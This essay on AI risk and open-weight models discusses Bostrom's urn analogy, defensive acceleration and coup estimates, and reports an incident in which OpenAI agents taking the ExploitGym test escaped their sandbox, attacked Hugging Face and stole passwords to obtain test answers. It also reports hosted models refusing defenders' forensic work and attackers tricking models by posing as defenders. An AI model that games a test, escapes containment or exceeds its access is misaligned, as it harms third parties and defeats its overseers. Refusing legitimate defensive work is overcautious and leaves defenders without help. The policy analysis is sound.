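Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument about dispersed technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (mainly beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Very few people want to destroy a city, but among billions some do, and any of them could have done it.

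Suppose each holder of a dangerous AI model has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If *n* people or groups hold such a model, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.5 per cent with five holders and about 63 per cent with a thousand. The figure for five holders is probably too low, since they would be leading companies, which have the strongest models and experiment with them most.

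Bostrom thought escaping such a world would require much stronger global governance and policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt. He imagined everyone wearing a device that constantly records them, and acknowledged that such surveillance could help a tyrant. A government that fully followed his reasoning would build much of what Davidson fears.

As of 2026, there is good evidence that AI can carry out serious cyberattacks. Access controls are also unreliable. In some recent AI-enabled breaches, attackers tricked models into helping by claiming to be defenders, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used models including GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and a stronger, unreleased one. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber skills, so early in 2027 anyone may be able to download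 a model about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol. Open models will take longer to match the unreleased model.

No comparable case in biology is publicly known. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and wanted to kill large numbers of people. It sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 but made no one seriously ill, because it had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. Two years later it killed at least 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. People worry about AI models that can troubleshoot laboratory work because a good AI tutor might have caught the mistake with the strain, though it might not have given the cult the practical skill to produce and spread the anthrax.

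The July attack led Amodei to say he was terrified of both cyber and biological attacks, because the attacker has a structural advantage (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). That advantage is probably greater in biology, because a company can distribute a software fix in hours, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes months.

### Building defences instead

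In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the choice between a few powerful developers and thousands of dangerous ones. They argue that governments should instead make society resilient to AI's harms. They think limits on who may have powerful models will be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and will leave everyone depending on a few models with the same weaknesses. They also think many of the best defences are outside the model. A request to a chatbot for a friendly email about an invoice doesn't show whether the user is a fraudster, but the recipient's email provider can look for suspicious links and senders.

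Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration is similar but puts more emphasis on speeding up technology that helps defenders more than attackers. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software with mathematical proofs of security. In January 2025 he wrote that if liability for harm proved too weak, he would favour hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

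In the earlier arithmetic, defences that stop 99 per cent of catastrophes would cut the yearly risk with a thousand holders from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. With 100,000 holders, the risk would be back at 63 per cent. Defences therefore have to keep improving as dangerous models spread, and a bank can afford this more easily than a rural hospital that still runs ten-year-old software. It's also unclear whether defenders can block 99 per cent of biological attacks, although cleaner air would help against diseases nobody has identified yet.

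### The Hugging Face attack

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI can turn security weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the model's guardrails for the test (Willison, 2026).

The agents first exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, software that supplied code packages to their supposedly sealed test environment, and reached the internet. They then took over a service that a customer of another company, Modal, had left unsecured, and used it as a base. From there they fed Hugging Face a malicious dataset that ran their code on its machines, and they collected passwords and moved between its internal systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' roughly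 17,600 actions failed, and that whenever they sent a destructive command to the cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates it.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only over the following weekend, and the company admitted its role on 21 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company later reviewed the incident with the security firm CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour.

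People who want more open models stress what happened to the defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's engineers gave the attackers' commands to leading American models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The engineers then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. The disclosure doesn't name the American models, but according to Forlini, Hugging Face's later report identifies them as Anthropic's Claude models Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

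Some news reports exaggerated the Chinese model's role. Perrigo wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only because it used a Chinese model, and CNA's headline credited Chinese AI with helping to stop the agent. In its disclosure, Hugging Face says a monitoring system that uses a language model flagged the attack, but the company doesn't name that model. It mentions the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, only for the later analysis of more than 17,000 logged events. That analysis still mattered because it showed which passwords the agents had touched and took hours instead of days.

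Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, and adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept stolen passwords and attack data inside the company, so an open model would have been useful even if Claude had answered every question. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a firm without a very expensive server was "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop computers would be enough, though nobody in the discussion tested this.

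The Chinese state outlet ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026) reported that David Sacks wrote there was no reason to restrict American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He is right if GLM-5.2 would help an attacker as much as Claude would, but if Claude is better at hacking, its refusals still deny attackers some help. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting honest defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage, and that this will get worse as unrestricted open models improve. His argument supports giving defenders better tools, but it also implies that open models are helping attackers.

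Dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open security tools, and many of them signed a letter asking the US government not to ban open-weight models. Anthropic neither joined the alliance nor signed the letter. Amodei repeated his call for the government to test both open and closed models before release, and thought the tests should show whether open models add risk.

Neither such tests nor a ban on open models would have prevented this attack, which happened inside the developer before release. The incident is better evidence for rules on internal testing and for outside monitoring of the developer, since OpenAI didn't notice the attack for days. Having only a few companies at the frontier did help afterwards. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its unreleased model, which would have been impossible if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

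On 21 July OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets trusted defenders use more of its models' capabilities. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that companies should build more of this kind of controlled access and keep their safeguards. Earlier access would have saved Hugging Face time. But OpenAI, whose models caused the attack, also decides who counts as a trusted defender, and a small firm it has never heard of might have to wait.

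### How likely each danger is

Davidson told Filan that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He thought a takeover by AI itself was roughly as likely. Engineered pandemics are a greater danger if many people have powerful AI, and the best-known estimate of that risk comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

| Estimate by | Event | Chance |
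|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2025) | AI-enabled coup in the United States | about 10% |
| An author of Forethought's note on timelines (2026) | Coup in a dominant United States | 22% if full automation comes by 2027, 7% if by 2045 |
| Davidson (2025) | Takeover by AI | about 10% |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe from AI that people fail to align, within a century | 10% |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, within a century | about 3% |

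These numbers measure different things. Ord counts only events that permanently destroy humanity's prospects, which excludes most coups and even a pandemic that killed a hundred million people. His pandemic figure also includes diseases that people engineer without AI. The Forethought author's risk estimate is three times as high for 2027 as for 2045, partly because early automation would leave less time to build checks on power.

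Davidson thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligence and that their leaders would want more power. He was less sure that any of them would do something blatantly illegal, or that the technology would work well enough. If each of those last two steps has a 40 per cent chance, the overall chance is 16 per cent, roughly in the range of his estimate. He also wondered whether to add the risk from companies to the risk from presidents. If each risk were 10 per cent and the two were independent, the combined risk would be 19 per cent.

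Both estimates also depend on how hard people think it is to control AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argued that human plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the takeover, and those systems could then easily keep power for themselves. Someone who thinks AI will be very hard to align should therefore expect some attempted coups to end in rule by AI. Davidson expects companies to be able to give models hidden loyalties well before models can scheme on their own, so he sees a period in which a human plot could succeed.

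Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates like these are too unreliable to guide policy, because they have no past cases or accepted theory behind them. They prefer measures that help in many possible futures. Davidson's remedies meet that standard fairly well, since he thinks company transparency, model testing, whistleblower protection and monitoring of large-scale computing all help against both coups and misaligned AI. The two goals conflict mainly over whether to merge the developers into one project. Open-weight models create a harder conflict, because a rule that kept a dangerous model from many careless users would also keep it from the next company in Hugging Face's position.
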